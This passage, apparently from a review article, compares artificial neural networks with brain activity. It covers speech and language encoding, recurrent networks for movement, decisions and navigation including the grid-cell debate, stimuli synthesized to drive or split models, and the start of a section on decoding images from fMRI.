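When patients spoke, the language activations predicted the inferior frontal gyrus best about 500 milliseconds before a word began, and the speech activations predicted the movement and touch areas best about 200 milliseconds before. When patients listened, the speech activations predicted the STG best about 50 milliseconds after the word began, and the language activations predicted the inferior frontal gyrus best about 250 milliseconds after. Neighboring words are correlated in both speaking and listening,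 so these correlations do not easily explain why predictions were best before the word began in speaking and after it began in listening.

### Letters that stand in for sounds

Text models such as BERT process no sound, yet they can predict activity in early auditory cortex while people listen to a story. Oota, Çelik and colleagues investigated why in *Speech language models lack important brain-relevant semantics* (2023), using fMRI from six people who had both read and heard the same stories. They tested three text models and two speech models, wav2vec 2.0 and Whisper.

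Their method removes a simple feature from a model's activations and then checks how much of the brain prediction is left. Let $W$ be the table of activations, with one row per brain image, and $L$ the values of the feature, such as the number of letters in the words spoken during each two-second image. A ridge regression predicts the activations from the feature, and subtracting the prediction leaves the residual $R$:

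$$\hat\theta=\arg\min_\theta \lVert W-L\theta\rVert_F^2+\lambda\lVert\theta\rVert_F^2,\qquad R=W-L\hat\theta$$

If a unit's activation rises by 0.1 per letter and an image covers 30 letters, the procedure subtracts 3 from that unit's activation for that image. The researchers then fit the usual encoding model to $R$ instead of $W$. Any drop in the score comes from information that the feature can supply.

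The text models' fit to early auditory cortex came almost entirely from simple properties of the text, above all the number of letters. Words with more letters usually contain more speech sounds, so the letter count is a rough measure of how much speech the listener heard during each brain image. In the language regions, removing these properties left most of the text models' fit intact.

After the simple features were removed, the speech models still predicted early auditory cortex well, so they contain information about sound that those features lack. But their fit in language regions fell to chance, both when people listened and when they read. Giving the models up to 64 seconds of sound did not change this. In these regions, removing features of the speech sounds from wav2vec 2.0 eliminated 80% to 100% of the fit. *Improving Semantic Understanding in Speech Language Models via Brain-tuning*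 (2024) trains speech models on brain recordings to try to add the information about meaning that they lack.

The procedure can remove too much. A pair of adjacent speech sounds is almost enough to identify some short words, and removing information about these pairs from BERT lowered its fit in language regions by 20% to 40%. Removing sound features from a speech model may also remove some information about which words were spoken. This is unlikely to explain a drop to chance, because the text models kept much of their fit.

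In the conversation study, Goldstein and colleagues found that Whisper's language activations predicted the brain better when the decoder received the sound as well as the text, even in the inferior frontal gyrus. They took this as a sign that language areas combine speech with word-level information. Simple sound features could also have produced some of the gain, and Oota and colleagues' procedure could test this.

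### How hearing compares with vision

As in vision, networks predict the cortex much better after training, whether or not the training uses labels, and the choice of training data matters. But the relation between task performance and brain prediction has held up better in hearing. Kell and colleagues tested 57 architectures at 14 stages of training, 798 networks in all, and found a correlation of 0.87 between how well a network recognized words and how well it predicted the auditory cortex. Many of these networks were still poor at the task, however, and in vision, too, the correlation was strong among weaker networks and broke down only among the most accurate ones.

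*Better audio representations are more brain-like* (2025) is a more demanding test because it includes recent, high-performing self-supervised models. Across 36 audio models and two fMRI datasets, overall performance on six tasks involving speech, music and environmental sounds correlated with brain alignment at more than 0.8. Audio models may not yet have reached the level of performance at which image classifiers started to diverge from the brain. Alternatively, the six varied tasks may represent the uses of hearing better than labeling photographs represents the uses of vision.

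The training task also appears to matter more in hearing than in vision. In large surveys of vision, networks trained with different objectives predicted responses in the visual cortex almost equally well, whereas in Tuckute and colleagues' experiment the task affected which responses a network predicted best. Some of this contrast may come from the analysis, because the vision surveys mostly averaged scores over whole areas, while Tuckute and colleagues saw the clearest differences between tasks after separating the responses to speech, music and pitch.

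## Networks trained to move, remember, navigate and smell

Researchers usually judge networks for vision, language and hearing by how well they predict the brain's response to a stimulus. Reaching for a cup, remembering a direction or finding the way home in the dark depends more on activity that the brain sustains by itself. For these abilities, researchers compare the network and the brain on how activity changes over time and which circuits produce the change.

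### Activity as a path through state space

Most of these studies use recurrent networks, in which activity depends on the current input and on the network's own activity a moment earlier. Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024), in *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, use a common form of the update equation, here without its noise term:

$$\tau\frac{dh}{dt}=-h+\sigma\left(W_{\text{rec}}h+W_{\text{in}}u+b\right)$$

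Here $h$ lists the activations of all the units, and $u$ is the input. $W_{\text{rec}}$ holds the weights between units, and $W_{\text{in}}$ holds the weights from the input to the units. The constants $b$ set each unit's baseline, $\sigma$ is the nonlinear function, and $\tau$ sets how quickly activity changes. The term $-h$ makes activity fade unless the connections or the input sustain it.

State space has one axis for each unit, so the network's activity at any moment is a point, and its activity over time is a path. At a fixed point, the right-hand side of the equation is zero and the activity stays where it is. The fixed point is stable if activity that starts nearby returns to it. A line attractor is a line of fixed points. Activity pushed off the line returns to it, and activity on the line stays where it is, so the network can use the position of its activity along the line to store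 a quantity, such as the evidence so far for turning right. Similarly, a ring of fixed points can store a direction.

Two units are enough to make a line attractor. Suppose the first unit sustains its own activity and the second copies the first. Any state in which the two are equal is then a fixed point. If the network starts at (3, 3) and an input pulse raises the first unit by 4, the state jumps to (7, 3), and the second unit catches up to give (7, 7). If the pulse raises the second unit instead, the state jumps to (3, 7) and falls back to (3, 3), so the network stores only pulses to the first unit. The lasting change in each unit is the dot product $s\cdot i$ of the pulse $i$ with a "selection vector" $s$, which here is (1, 0).

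### Producing movement

In 2012 Mark Churchland and colleagues found that much of the activity in monkeys' motor cortex during reaching was predictable from the activity just before it. The activity tended to follow a rotating path through state space, and such rotations could serve as building blocks for patterns of muscle activity.

David Sussillo and colleagues tested this idea in 2015 by training recurrent networks to turn a simple signal about the coming reach into the muscle activity recorded from monkeys. The networks resembled motor cortex when training also penalized large weights, high activity and complicated dynamics. Networks trained without these penalties could also produce the muscle activity, but resembled motor cortex less.

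The training used no brain recordings, so the match supports the shared-task view. But the match also required the researchers to favor simple solutions. This constraint is similar to the contravariance principle's assumption that a network is only just large enough for its task.

### Many tasks in one network

An animal uses one brain for many tasks. In 2019 Guangyu Robert Yang and colleagues trained a single recurrent network on 20 tasks that involved remembering, deciding, categorizing and withholding responses. The network's units formed clusters, and silencing one cluster impaired a set of related tasks.

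Driscoll and colleagues explained why by finding the fixed points in networks trained on 15 similar tasks. In one task, the network had to remember a direction and then respond in that direction, and in another, in the opposite direction. The network used the same ring attractor to hold the response in memory in both tasks. When the researchers gradually changed the input that specified the task, the ring moved smoothly without breaking up. They call reusable pieces like this ring dynamical motifs.

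Two tasks with little in common did not share fixed points in this way, so putting many tasks into one network was not enough to produce the sharing. Networks almost ten times as large still shared motifs, so a shortage of units did not explain it either. Silencing a cluster of units damaged the motif it supported and impaired the tasks that depended on it.

The clusters were easy to find only when the units' activity could not be negative. When activity could be negative, the network still had similar clusters, but they did not line up with individual units. A researcher who compared a network with a brain one unit at a time could therefore miss a shared motif.

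These results come from artificial networks, and testing them by training an animal on 15 tasks would take a very long time. Silencing cells is a more practical test. *Toward a foundational brain model of intelligence* (Xiao-Jing Wang, 2026) describes a network with one excitatory and three inhibitory cell types that learned to sort cards by a hidden rule, a classic test of the frontal lobes. Its activity under the two rules occupied nearly perpendicular parts of state space. Silencing one inhibitory type reduced the angle between them, and performance fell to chance. Experimenters can test this prediction directly because that cell type exists in the brain.

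### One solution or several

If a task forces a particular solution, separately trained networks should find the same one. *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019) compared many networks on three tasks. The geometry of their activity varied considerably with the architecture and the nonlinear function, but the arrangement of their fixed points varied far less. Two networks could therefore look quite different under RSA or CKA even though they perform a task in much the same way. The fixed-point comparison worked only for networks with the same number of fixed points, but the vast majority met this condition.

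Experiments on decisions show that networks and animals can share an attractor and still differ in how they use it. In 2013 Valerio Mante and colleagues recorded from the prefrontal cortex of monkeys watching moving colored dots. A cue told the monkeys whether to report the direction or the color. Information about the irrelevant feature still reached prefrontal cortex. *Prefrontal cortex exhibits multi-dimensional dynamic encoding during decision-making* (Aoi, Mante and Pillow, 2020) confirmed this with a different analysis. Mante and colleagues also trained a recurrent network on the task, and its activity followed similar paths through state space. The network ignored the irrelevant feature by changing its selection vector, and they suggested that the brain does the same.

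Pagan, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Individual variability of neural computations underlying flexible decisions*, worked out what else could produce the behavior. For a pulse of evidence to count only when it is relevant, $s\cdot i$ must be larger in the relevant context. The difference between contexts has two parts:

$$\Delta(s\cdot i)=\bar{s}\cdot\Delta i+\Delta s\cdot\bar{i}$$

A bar means the average over the two contexts, and $\Delta$ means the difference between them. The first part comes from a change in the input and the second from a change in the network's own dynamics. The change in the input can point along the line attractor or at right angles to it, so there are three solutions in total. The two-unit network can implement all three, starting from (3, 3).

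| What changes with the context | When the pulse is relevant | When it is irrelevant |
|---|---|---|
| Which unit copies the other | (7, 3), then (7, 7) | (7, 3), then (3, 3) |
| Input along the line: the pulse reaches both units or neither | (7, 7) at once | (3, 3) throughout |
| Input at right angles to the line: the pulse reaches the first unit or the second | (7, 3), then (7, 7) | (3, 7), then (3, 3) |

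All three give the same final answer, but they differ in timing. Position along the line depends on the average of the two units. In the second row, this average differs between contexts from the start (7 versus 3). In the other rows, it starts at 5 in both contexts and diverges as the network settles.

Pagan and colleagues looked for these differences in rats they trained to listen to 1.3 seconds of randomly timed clicks and judge either which side most came from or whether most were high or low in pitch. They recorded 3,495 neurons in seven rats. All the rats performed well, but the effect of context on a click was immediate in some and gradual in others, and could differ between location and pitch within one rat.

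The timing of context's effect also predicted behavior. If context acts gradually, a click just before the decision has too little time to be treated differently in the two contexts, whereas an immediate effect applies equally to early and late clicks. The neural and behavioral measures of this timing had a correlation of −0.73, and the theory predicts a negative correlation. Pagan and colleagues computed the two measures from clicks in different halves of the trial, so the correlation did not come from using the same data twice.

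When they trained 1,000 recurrent networks on the task, most ended up near the solution in which the selection vector changes. But networks they designed to use any mixture of the three solutions also produced paths like those recorded in rats and monkeys. The resemblance Mante and colleagues found therefore did not identify the brain's mechanism. Soldado-Magraner, Mante and Sahani (2024) reached a similar conclusion in *Inferring context-dependent computations through linear approximations of prefrontal cortex dynamics*. They found that a model with changing dynamics and a model with changing inputs fitted monkey recordings equally well.

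This is a serious difficulty for the shared-task view. The trained networks reached similar solutions partly because of the training procedure, and rats used a wider range, so the similarity among the networks doesn't show that the task has only one good solution.

### Grid cells and path integration

The sharpest dispute over trained networks concerns grid cells, which lie in the entorhinal cortex, next to the hippocampus. As an animal explores a room, each grid cell fires at many places arranged in a regular triangular pattern. Place cells in the hippocampus usually fire at one or a few places, with no regular pattern.

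*If Grid Cells Are the Answer, What Is the Question?* (Dorrell and Whittington, 2026) lists what a theory has to explain besides this pattern. Grid cells come in modules, groups of cells that have the same pattern shifted to different positions. An animal has several modules with different spacings. Other cells fire only when the animal is at a grid position and facing a particular direction.

Grid cells appear to support path integration, the tracking of position by adding up one's own movements. Mice with a genetic change that disrupted grid cells, but left other spatial cells intact, were worse at path integration. Grouping grid cells into modules would help with this task. In a corridor with 15 positions, a place code with one cell per position needs 15 cells. Two modules, one of three cells that repeats every three positions and one of five cells that repeats every five, need only eight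 cells in total, because each position activates a different pair. When the animal takes a step, activity in each module moves on by one cell, wherever the animal is.

In 2018 two groups reported grid-like units in networks trained to path-integrate. Christopher Cueva and Xue-Xin Wei found grids that were often square. Andrea Banino and colleagues at DeepMind reported hexagonal ones, but *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells* (Sorscher, Mel and colleagues, 2023) found that these units had grid scores no higher than those of smoothed random noise.

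Sorscher and colleagues obtained much more regular hexagons with two changes. They prevented activity from being negative, and they trained the network to report its position through simulated place cells with inhibitory surrounds. Each place cell responded most at its preferred position and fell below zero in a ring around it. The theory, which they had first presented in *A unified theory for the origin of grid cells* (2019), concerns the pattern $g$ of one unit's activity across the room:

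$$\min_g\;\lVert P-gg^{\top}P\rVert^2+\text{penalty}(g),\qquad g^{\top}g=1$$

$P$ is the table of place-cell activity at every position. The first term rewards a pattern from which $P$ is easy to reconstruct, and the penalty discourages negative activity.

The best patterns consist of waves across the room, and the shape of the place cells determines which waves matter. If each place cell is a narrow bump of width $\sigma_1$ minus a broader bump of width $\sigma_2$ with the same total volume, a wave with spatial frequency $k$ has strength

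$$e^{-\sigma_1^2k^2/2}-e^{-\sigma_2^2k^2/2}.$$

This is zero for a perfectly flat wave and close to zero for very fine ripples, so it peaks in between. When the widths are 12 and 24 centimeters, the strongest waves in a large room have crests about 78 centimeters apart. Three such waves at 60 degrees to one another add up to a hexagonal grid. Their sum ranges from −1.5 to 3, while the sum of two perpendicular waves ranges from −2 to 2, so requiring activity to be non-negative favors the hexagonal grid.

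### Thousands of networks without grids

This formula includes neither velocity nor any updating of position. Sorscher and colleagues also found hexagons in a simple feedforward network that did no path integration. Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete (2022), in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*, therefore asked how often path integration leads to grids when researchers vary the other choices. They trained over 11,000 networks in a simulated square room 2.2 meters wide. Most learned to track position to within 10 centimeters. They counted a network as possibly having grid cells if even one unit scored above a threshold.

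| How the network had to report its position | Grid-like units |
|---|---|
| Coordinates, or distance and angle | None |
| Place cells shaped like simple bumps | Almost none |
| Place cells with a surround, made by subtracting one Gaussian bump from another | Rare, and only in a narrow range of settings |
| Place cells with a surround, made by subtracting bumps scaled to a fixed total | Common at suitable widths |
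| The same, but with varied widths and several bumps per cell, as in real place cells | None |

These figures probably overstate how common grids are, because the search concentrated on settings close to those that had produced them before. The published papers described the third row, but their code used the fourth. When Schaeffer and colleagues searched the third row's most promising range, one of 1,086 runs outdid the fourth row's networks, and two repeats of that run from different random starting weights failed. Each network also developed only one grid spacing, which the researchers effectively chose by setting the width of the place cells. In the example above, doubling both widths would double the spacing.

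Sorscher and colleagues published a reply in 2022. According to *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators* (Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues, 2023), Sorscher and colleagues took the criticism as an accusation of undisclosed fine-tuning and argued that the theory already accounted for the negative results. They also argued that grids persist when the place cells' width changes, and that simple bumps can produce grids with the right settings, for which they supplied new code.

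Schaeffer and colleagues answered that the reply had varied the width only from 11 to 13 centimeters, whereas they had tested 8 to 20 centimeters and found that grids failed within that range. The new code used a different architecture and randomly switched off half of the relevant units during training. Without this random switching, the grids disappeared but path integration still worked. They also found that preventing negative activity increased square patterns as well as hexagonal ones, which the theory had not predicted.

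Sorscher and colleagues are right that their theory predicts when grids will appear, and they do call inhibitory surrounds essential in their 2023 paper. But the paper's first highlight mentions only path integration and nonnegative firing. A reader could easily conclude that navigation itself produces hexagonal grids, which the results from the 11,000 networks rule out. Real place cells also do not seem to have inhibitory surrounds.

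### What path integration adds

Path integration still explains why the grids in a real module are aligned, which the place-cell targets do not. Dorrell and Whittington point out that networks trained only to represent position can develop hexagonal grids, but these fall into two groups rotated by 30 degrees from each other. Adding path integration aligns the groups. Alignment makes it easy to update the represented position but makes the code inefficient, because if one cell in the module cannot distinguish two positions, no other cell in it can either.

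Several modules form when training also directs its reward mainly to separating positions that the network still easily confuses. A network rewarded for pushing apart positions it already distinguishes well forms only one module. Dorrell and Whittington conclude that grid cells are the best code for position when the code must also support path integration, neurons are scarce, and activity is low and never negative.

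Networks trained to navigate have reproduced the best-known cells in the brain's navigation system but do not use them as the brain seems to. In the brain, cells that respond to both position and heading appear to shift activity from one grid cell to the next, and estimates of the wiring fit this. Standard recurrent networks instead develop units that fire in parallel bands and use these to track movement along separate directions. Some can path-integrate without their grid units.

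A high predictivity score did not reveal the problem. In 2021 Aran Nayebi and colleagues reported that networks of this kind predicted activity in the entorhinal cortex of mice nearly as well as other mice did. Schaeffer and colleagues suspect that the networks scored well because their activity varied in many independent directions, which gives a regression more to work with. They measured this with the participation ratio:

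$$\frac{\left(\sum_r\lambda_r\right)^2}{\sum_r\lambda_r^2}$$

Here $\lambda_r$ is the variance along direction $r$. Four directions with equal variance give a ratio of 4, while variances of 9, 1, 1 and 1 give 1.7. Networks with higher ratios predicted the mouse data better, and other groups found the same relation in vision and hearing. This is only a correlation, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge, but it could explain good scores even if the networks and brains share no mechanism.

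### Odors, maps and what researchers build in

Smell is a more favorable case for emergence. In a fly, each smell neuron generally carries one type of receptor, and neurons with the same receptor send their signals to the same relay point, a glomerulus. The signals then spread to a much larger group of neurons, the Kenyon cells, each of which takes input from a handful of glomeruli in no obvious pattern. In 2021 Peter Wang and colleagues trained a network to classify simulated odors, and it developed the same wiring, with one receptor type per relay unit and about seven inputs for each unit in the larger layer.

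The researchers modeled the layers and their sizes on the fly's olfactory system, so the expansion into a large layer did not emerge from training. But the training target was only the odor's category, which contains nothing resembling a glomerulus. Mice evolved a similar arrangement separately, which also suggests that the task favors it.

Topographic networks, in which training penalizes differences between neighboring units' responses, fall between this case and the grid cells. Eshed Margalit and colleagues (2024) trained one without labels. An early layer developed a map of edge angles with pinwheels, points around which the preferred angle rotates, as in V1. A later layer developed patches that responded to faces, bodies and places. The penalty makes some kind of smooth map almost inevitable, so smoothness is not evidence about the brain. The pinwheels and face patches are better evidence,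 because the penalty was not specific to angles or faces.

The same reasoning applies to grid cells. The spacing of the grid was built in, since the place-cell targets already favored waves of a certain length. The alignment of the grids is evidence about path integration, because it appears when researchers add that task and disappears when they remove it. To tell which features were built in and which come from the task, researchers have to vary their own design choices and report the networks that failed as well as those that worked.

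A prediction made before the recordings exist would be even stronger evidence. Schaeffer and colleagues think it highly unlikely that anyone would have predicted grid cells from networks trained to path-integrate. Hand-designed attractor models, however, predicted that two grid cells that fire together in one room would also fire together in another room and during sleep, and later recordings confirmed this.

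## Testing models with stimuli made to drive neurons or split the models

In vision, researchers can easily use a network to design a new image and predict a neuron's response before they show the image to the animal and record. Ordinary photographs are a weaker test. Prince, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Parametric control along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences*, note that hundreds of networks predict responses in high-level visual cortex with correlations within 0.1 of one another.

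Photographs rarely separate features that normally occur together, and they are a tiny sample of what an eye could see. Ponce, Xiao and colleagues (2019) calculate in *Evolving Images for Visual Neurons Using a Deep Generative Network* that a patch of 100 by 100 pixels, each black or white, has about $10^{3{,}010}$ possible patterns.

### From an encoding model to a new image

Let $f(x)=w\cdot\phi(x)$ be an encoding model's prediction for an image $x$, with $\phi(x)$ the layer's activations and $w$ the fitted weights. Every step from the pixels to the prediction is a known formula, so a computer can calculate the gradient, which lists how much the prediction would change with each pixel. The researchers keep the network fixed and change the image a little in that direction, again and again:

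$$x_{t+1}=x_t+\eta\,\nabla_x f(x_t)$$

Here $\eta$ sets the size of each step. Suppose brightening one pixel by one unit raises the predicted response by 0.3 spikes, and brightening another by one unit lowers it by 0.1. With $\eta=10$, the first pixel becomes 3 units brighter and the second 1 unit darker, and the prediction rises by about 0.9 + 0.1 = 1 spike. After many steps, an image that started as random noise can have a far higher predicted response than any photograph. The researchers then show this image to the same animal, often the next day, and record from the same neuron.

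### Driving neurons in monkeys and mice

In 2019 Pouya Bashivan, Kohitij Kar and James DiCarlo used this method to control neurons in V4. According to MIT News' *Putting vision models to the test*, they mapped between 5 and 40 neurons at a time onto a network trained to recognize objects. The images they designed to excite a neuron raised its activity about 40% above its response to natural images, on average. They also tried the harder task of exciting one neuron while keeping its neighbors quiet, and succeeded with most of the neurons they tested. Although the model could produce images that strongly excited a neuron, its predictions of how strongly neurons would respond were only about 54% accurate for synthetic images, compared with nearly 90% for natural ones.

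In *Inception loops discover what excites neurons most*, Walker, Sinz and colleagues (2019) did a similar experiment on V1 in five mice. They recorded over 2,000 neurons in each mouse while it viewed 5,000 natural images, and trained a convolutional network directly on the responses. Overnight they used the network to synthesize the most exciting image for each of 150 neurons, and over the following days they showed these images to the mice. They compared the synthesized images with the best images from simpler models and with the most exciting of 5,000 new photographs, cropped to the same area.

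| Synthesized image compared with | Neurons that responded more to the synthesized image | Significantly more | Significantly less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter from a linear model | 569 of 750 | 228 | 10 |
| Best striped edge pattern | 131 of 150 | 93 | 2 |
| Best cropped photograph | 114 of 150 | 52 | 11 |

The first row pools all five mice, and the other rows come from one mouse. Many of the synthesized images contained corners, checkerboards or curved strokes, although textbooks describe V1 neurons as detectors of edges at particular angles. The model therefore led to a discovery about the neurons. The network learned from the mice's own brain responses rather than from a visual task, so this finding is not evidence for the shared-task view.

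### Letting the neuron guide the search

Ponce and colleagues used the firing of IT neurons in six monkeys, rather than a model of the neurons, to search for images that excite them. They made the images with a generative network, which turns a code of 4,096 numbers into an image. Each run began with 40 random textures. After each round, they kept the 10 images that excited the neuron most and added 30 new ones made by mixing and altering the codes of the previous images. A run lasted up to 250 rounds and took one to three hours.

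Firing in response to the synthetic images rose significantly in 45 of 46 runs. Ponce and colleagues also compared each site's strongest response to a synthetic image with its strongest response to a natural one. The two differed significantly in 25 runs, and the response to the synthetic image was stronger in 24 of those. One site responded slightly more strongly to photographs of an animal caretaker in a protective mask and gown.

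The generator limits what such a search can find, so Wang and Ponce (2026), in *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds*, ran two searches at once for each recording site in two monkeys. One generator mostly made textures without coherent objects, and the other made realistic objects. The table shows how often firing rose significantly.

| Area | Texture-like images | Object-like images |
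|---|---|---|
| V1 | 10 of 10 runs | 0 of 10 |
| V4 | 37 of 38 | 20 of 38 |
| Posterior IT | 67 of 106 | 65 of 106 |

In posterior IT, the two searches often ended with images that looked quite different overall but shared a local feature. For one site, one generator produced a curved brown surface and the other produced a bird with a similarly curved neck. The neurons there initially responded more to the textures and later more to the objects.

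When Wang and Ponce ran the same searches on units in artificial networks, the texture generator produced higher activations in every layer they tested, even the last, which classifies objects. The texture generator's greater flexibility may explain part of this advantage. But many posterior IT neurons responded equally well to both kinds of image under the same conditions, so the networks seem to depend on texture more than these neurons do.

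### Sentences that raise or lower brain activity

Text is harder to optimize than images because words, unlike pixels, can't be changed by small amounts. Tuckute, Sathe and colleagues (2024), in *Driving and suppressing the human language network using large language models*, therefore used a model to select sentences instead of synthesizing them. They fitted a GPT-based encoding model to fMRI responses to 1,000 varied sentences, then searched for new sentences that it predicted would produce very strong or very weak responses. The selected sentences raised and lowered activity in the language network of new participants, as predicted.

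When Tuckute and colleagues examined the chosen sentences, they found that surprisal and well-formedness were key to how strongly the language network responded. A researcher who knew this could probably have chosen effective sentences without GPT's internal activations. The experiment is good evidence that the encoding model captures something the language network responds to, but that something could be a few general properties of sentences.

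### Images on which models disagree

If two models make the same prediction, a correct prediction cannot favor either of them. Researchers therefore use controversial stimuli, which are optimized to make the models disagree. In 2020 Tal Golan and colleagues made controversial images of handwritten digits. Nikolaus Kriegeskorte, who worked on the study, describes it in the Zuckerman Institute's *Why are Scientists Looking to Provoke Disagreement Among AI Models* (2026), an interview about a review of such methods published in *Nature Reviews Neuroscience* in August 2026.

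For every pair of models and every pair of digits, Golan made images that one model confidently classified as the first digit and the other confidently classified as the second. Suppose the first model gives a probability of 99% to a 7 and the second gives 99% to a 3. If we treat these probabilities as predictions of what a person will see, a single answer of "3" favors the second model by at least 99 to 1. The same answer to an ordinary 3 that both models recognize with 99% confidence favors neither.

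The study compared two theories of recognition. Discriminative models detect the features that distinguish one digit from another, such as the sharp angle of a 7. Generative models also represent what a whole 3 can look like and compute how well that representation explains the image. Purely discriminative models could not account for people's judgments of the controversial images, and Kriegeskorte concludes that human vision combines a fast discriminative guess with generative computations.

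Both models in a pair can also be wrong. People may see no digit in an image that one model classifies as a 3 and the other as a 7. Kriegeskorte says that "we usually find that all our current models are wrong", though some are clearly less wrong than others. The method therefore ranks models, but the best one may still be poor.

### Images that a model cannot tell apart

Jenelle Feather and colleagues (2023) made model metamers of images as well as sounds. They started with noise and altered it until the activations in one layer of a network matched those for a natural image or sound. A network that discards the same information as a person should produce metamers that the person recognizes. Metamers from the late layers of leading vision and hearing networks were often completely unrecognizable to people.

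This exposes a limit of encoding models, which predict brain responses from weighted sums of a layer's activations. If a photograph of a dog and a noisy pattern produce the same activations in a layer, any encoding model fitted to that layer must predict the same brain response to both, even though a person sees a dog only in the photograph. Tests with ordinary photographs miss this error because they don't include such patterns.

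Other networks often failed to recognize one network's metamers too. Much of what a network ignores is therefore specific to that network and not required by the task. This is evidence against a strong version of contravariance, in which a hard task leaves little room for such differences. Changing the training made the metamers easier for people to recognize but did not remove the problem.

*Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* used Walker and Sinz's method to find which changes to an image don't affect the responses of V1 neurons. It combined these results with a wiring map and found that neurons tended to be unaffected by more kinds of change than the neurons that send them signals were. Modelers can look for the same pattern in successive layers of a network.

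### Setting a neuron's firing rate

An image that excites a neuron tests only the high end of the neuron's firing range. Prince and colleagues therefore tried to drive IT neurons to 11 different levels of firing. They compared two versions of the image classifier ResNet-50, one with ordinary training and one with adversarial training, in which the network learns to classify images correctly even after small changes designed to fool it. The two versions predicted the neurons' responses to photographs about equally well.

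For each of five sites in a monkey's IT, the researchers used each network to make 11 versions of each of ten photographs, with predicted responses ranging from low to high. They showed the monkey these images the next day. The table gives the average correlation between predicted and recorded responses.

| | First monkey | Second monkey |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | 0.470 | 0.308 |
| Adversarially trained ResNet-50 | 0.855 | 0.711 |

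The adversarially trained network mostly changed the contours of faces, while the ordinary one changed local textures such as hair and fur. Prince and colleagues also made controversial images, for which one network predicted high firing and the other predicted low firing. Only the adversarially trained network's predictions correlated positively with the recordings.

All the sites were in regions that respond strongly to faces, so the result might not have applied elsewhere. Binxu Wang (2025), in *SfN 2025 Nanosymposium*, described a larger experiment with ten networks and recordings from V3, V4 or IT in five macaques. All the networks except AlexNet had similar accuracy on photographs, but adversarially trained versions of ResNet and a vision transformer controlled the neurons best, with correlations above 0.8 at some sites. Prince, Wang and colleagues chose 11 target rates, some far beyond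 a neuron's usual range, for the October 2026 comparison of seemingly tied networks on the Kempner Institute blog.

*Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes* (2025) supports the same conclusion. Image changes too small for people to notice could greatly alter the responses that standard encoding models predicted, and changes designed for one architecture did not carry over to others. Changes designed with robust networks did carry over and altered the image in meaningful ways.

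These findings are compatible with those of Qian and colleagues, who found that adversarial training made networks no more like monkeys. Qian and colleagues compared how networks and monkeys ordered a fixed set of images, whereas the control experiments test which change to an image will move a neuron's response. A network can improve on the control test without ordering the images more as monkeys do.

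### Why good predictors can be poor controllers

Wang, Prince and colleagues (2026), in *A Regression Theory of Dissociation between Brain Prediction and Control*, attribute the difference between prediction and control to the regression. Predicting responses to photographs needs accurate weights only for features that vary a lot among photographs. To control a neuron, researchers change the image in the direction given by the weights, so errors in the other weights matter too.

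Suppose a neuron's response $y$ equals a shape feature $s$, which has a standard deviation of 1 across photographs. A fine-detail feature $h$ is unrelated to $s$ and has a standard deviation of only 0.1. The regression gives $\hat{y}=s+2h$ instead of $\hat{y}=s$. This error has little effect on photographs, where the predictions have a variance of 1 + 4 × 0.01 = 1.04 and correlate with the responses at $1/\sqrt{1.04}$, or 0.98.

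To raise the predicted response, the researchers change the image in the direction of the model's weights, which increases $s$ by 1 and $h$ by 2. The model predicts a rise of 1 + 2 × 2 = 5, but the neuron's response rises by only 1. The image now has 20 standard deviations more fine detail than a typical photograph. In a real recording, noise could easily hide such a small rise.

If a better model supplies an image in which $s$ is 5 higher and $h$ is unchanged, the faulty model correctly predicts a rise of 5. Wang and colleagues found this pattern in their control experiments. Some networks whose own images failed to drive neurons still predicted which images from other networks would drive them. The networks that failed at control also tended to add fine detail that had little effect on the neurons. Some networks may therefore fail because their weights are poorly fitted, and they could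 still contain the right features.

### What a steered neuron reveals about computation

Using a model to control neurons answers part of Bowers and colleagues' objection that networks may rely on features that only accompany those the brain uses. If a model uses fur to predict a neuron that responds to the shape of a face, images with altered fur will not change the neuron's firing as predicted. A model that passes this test has identified something in the image that causes the neuron to fire. The test is incomplete because a correlation between predicted and measured firing shows that they rise and fall together, but not that the neuron reaches the intended rates.

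Controlling a neuron's response gives much less evidence about how the brain computes it. Walker and Sinz drove mouse neurons with a network whose shared core had only three convolutional layers, which is not a realistic map of the path from the eye to V1. Ponce and colleagues drove neurons without modeling them at all. Their search could correct itself after every round, though, while an encoding model has to be right without that feedback. DiCarlo defended the V4 experiment on practical grounds: "Whether you understand how the model works or not, it's already useful", according to MIT News.

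That is the instrument view, but the control experiments also give its supporters a reason for caution, because a good score on photographs did not predict which networks could control a neuron's response. For the shared-task view, the results support some networks' account of what neurons respond to, but an image changes only the input to the visual system. To test whether the steps between the image and the response also match, researchers would have to disturb those steps directly, for instance by silencing part of V4 and the corresponding units in a network and comparing the effects on IT.

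## Decoding brain recordings and training networks on them

An encoding model predicts brain activity from a network's activations. Decoding uses a brain recording to infer what a person saw, heard or typed, usually with a network's help. Researchers can also train a network on brain recordings, which is called neural fine-tuning or brain-tuning. Both methods depend on networks and brains having something in common, so their results test how similar the two are. But an image generator can make a convincing picture from very little brain information, and training on brain data can improve a network for reasons unrelated to the brain.

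### From a scan to a picture

Most image decoders work in two steps. A regression first estimates a network's activations, or features, from the fMRI response to a photograph. A generative model then turns the estimated features into a picture.

In 2023 Yu Takagi and Shinji Nishimoto reconstructed images people had seen from their brain activity, using Stable Diffusion, a public model that makes pictures from written descriptions. Their data came from the Natural Scenes Dataset, a large collection of fMRI responses to photographs. Their decoder estimates two sets of features, as Shirakawa, Nagano and colleagues (2024) explain in *Spurious reconstruction from brain activity*. One set gives a rough first image. The other is CLIP's representation of captions that people wrote for the photograph, and it steers Stable Diffusion as a written prompt would. During testing, the decoder has to estimate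 the caption features from the scan alone.

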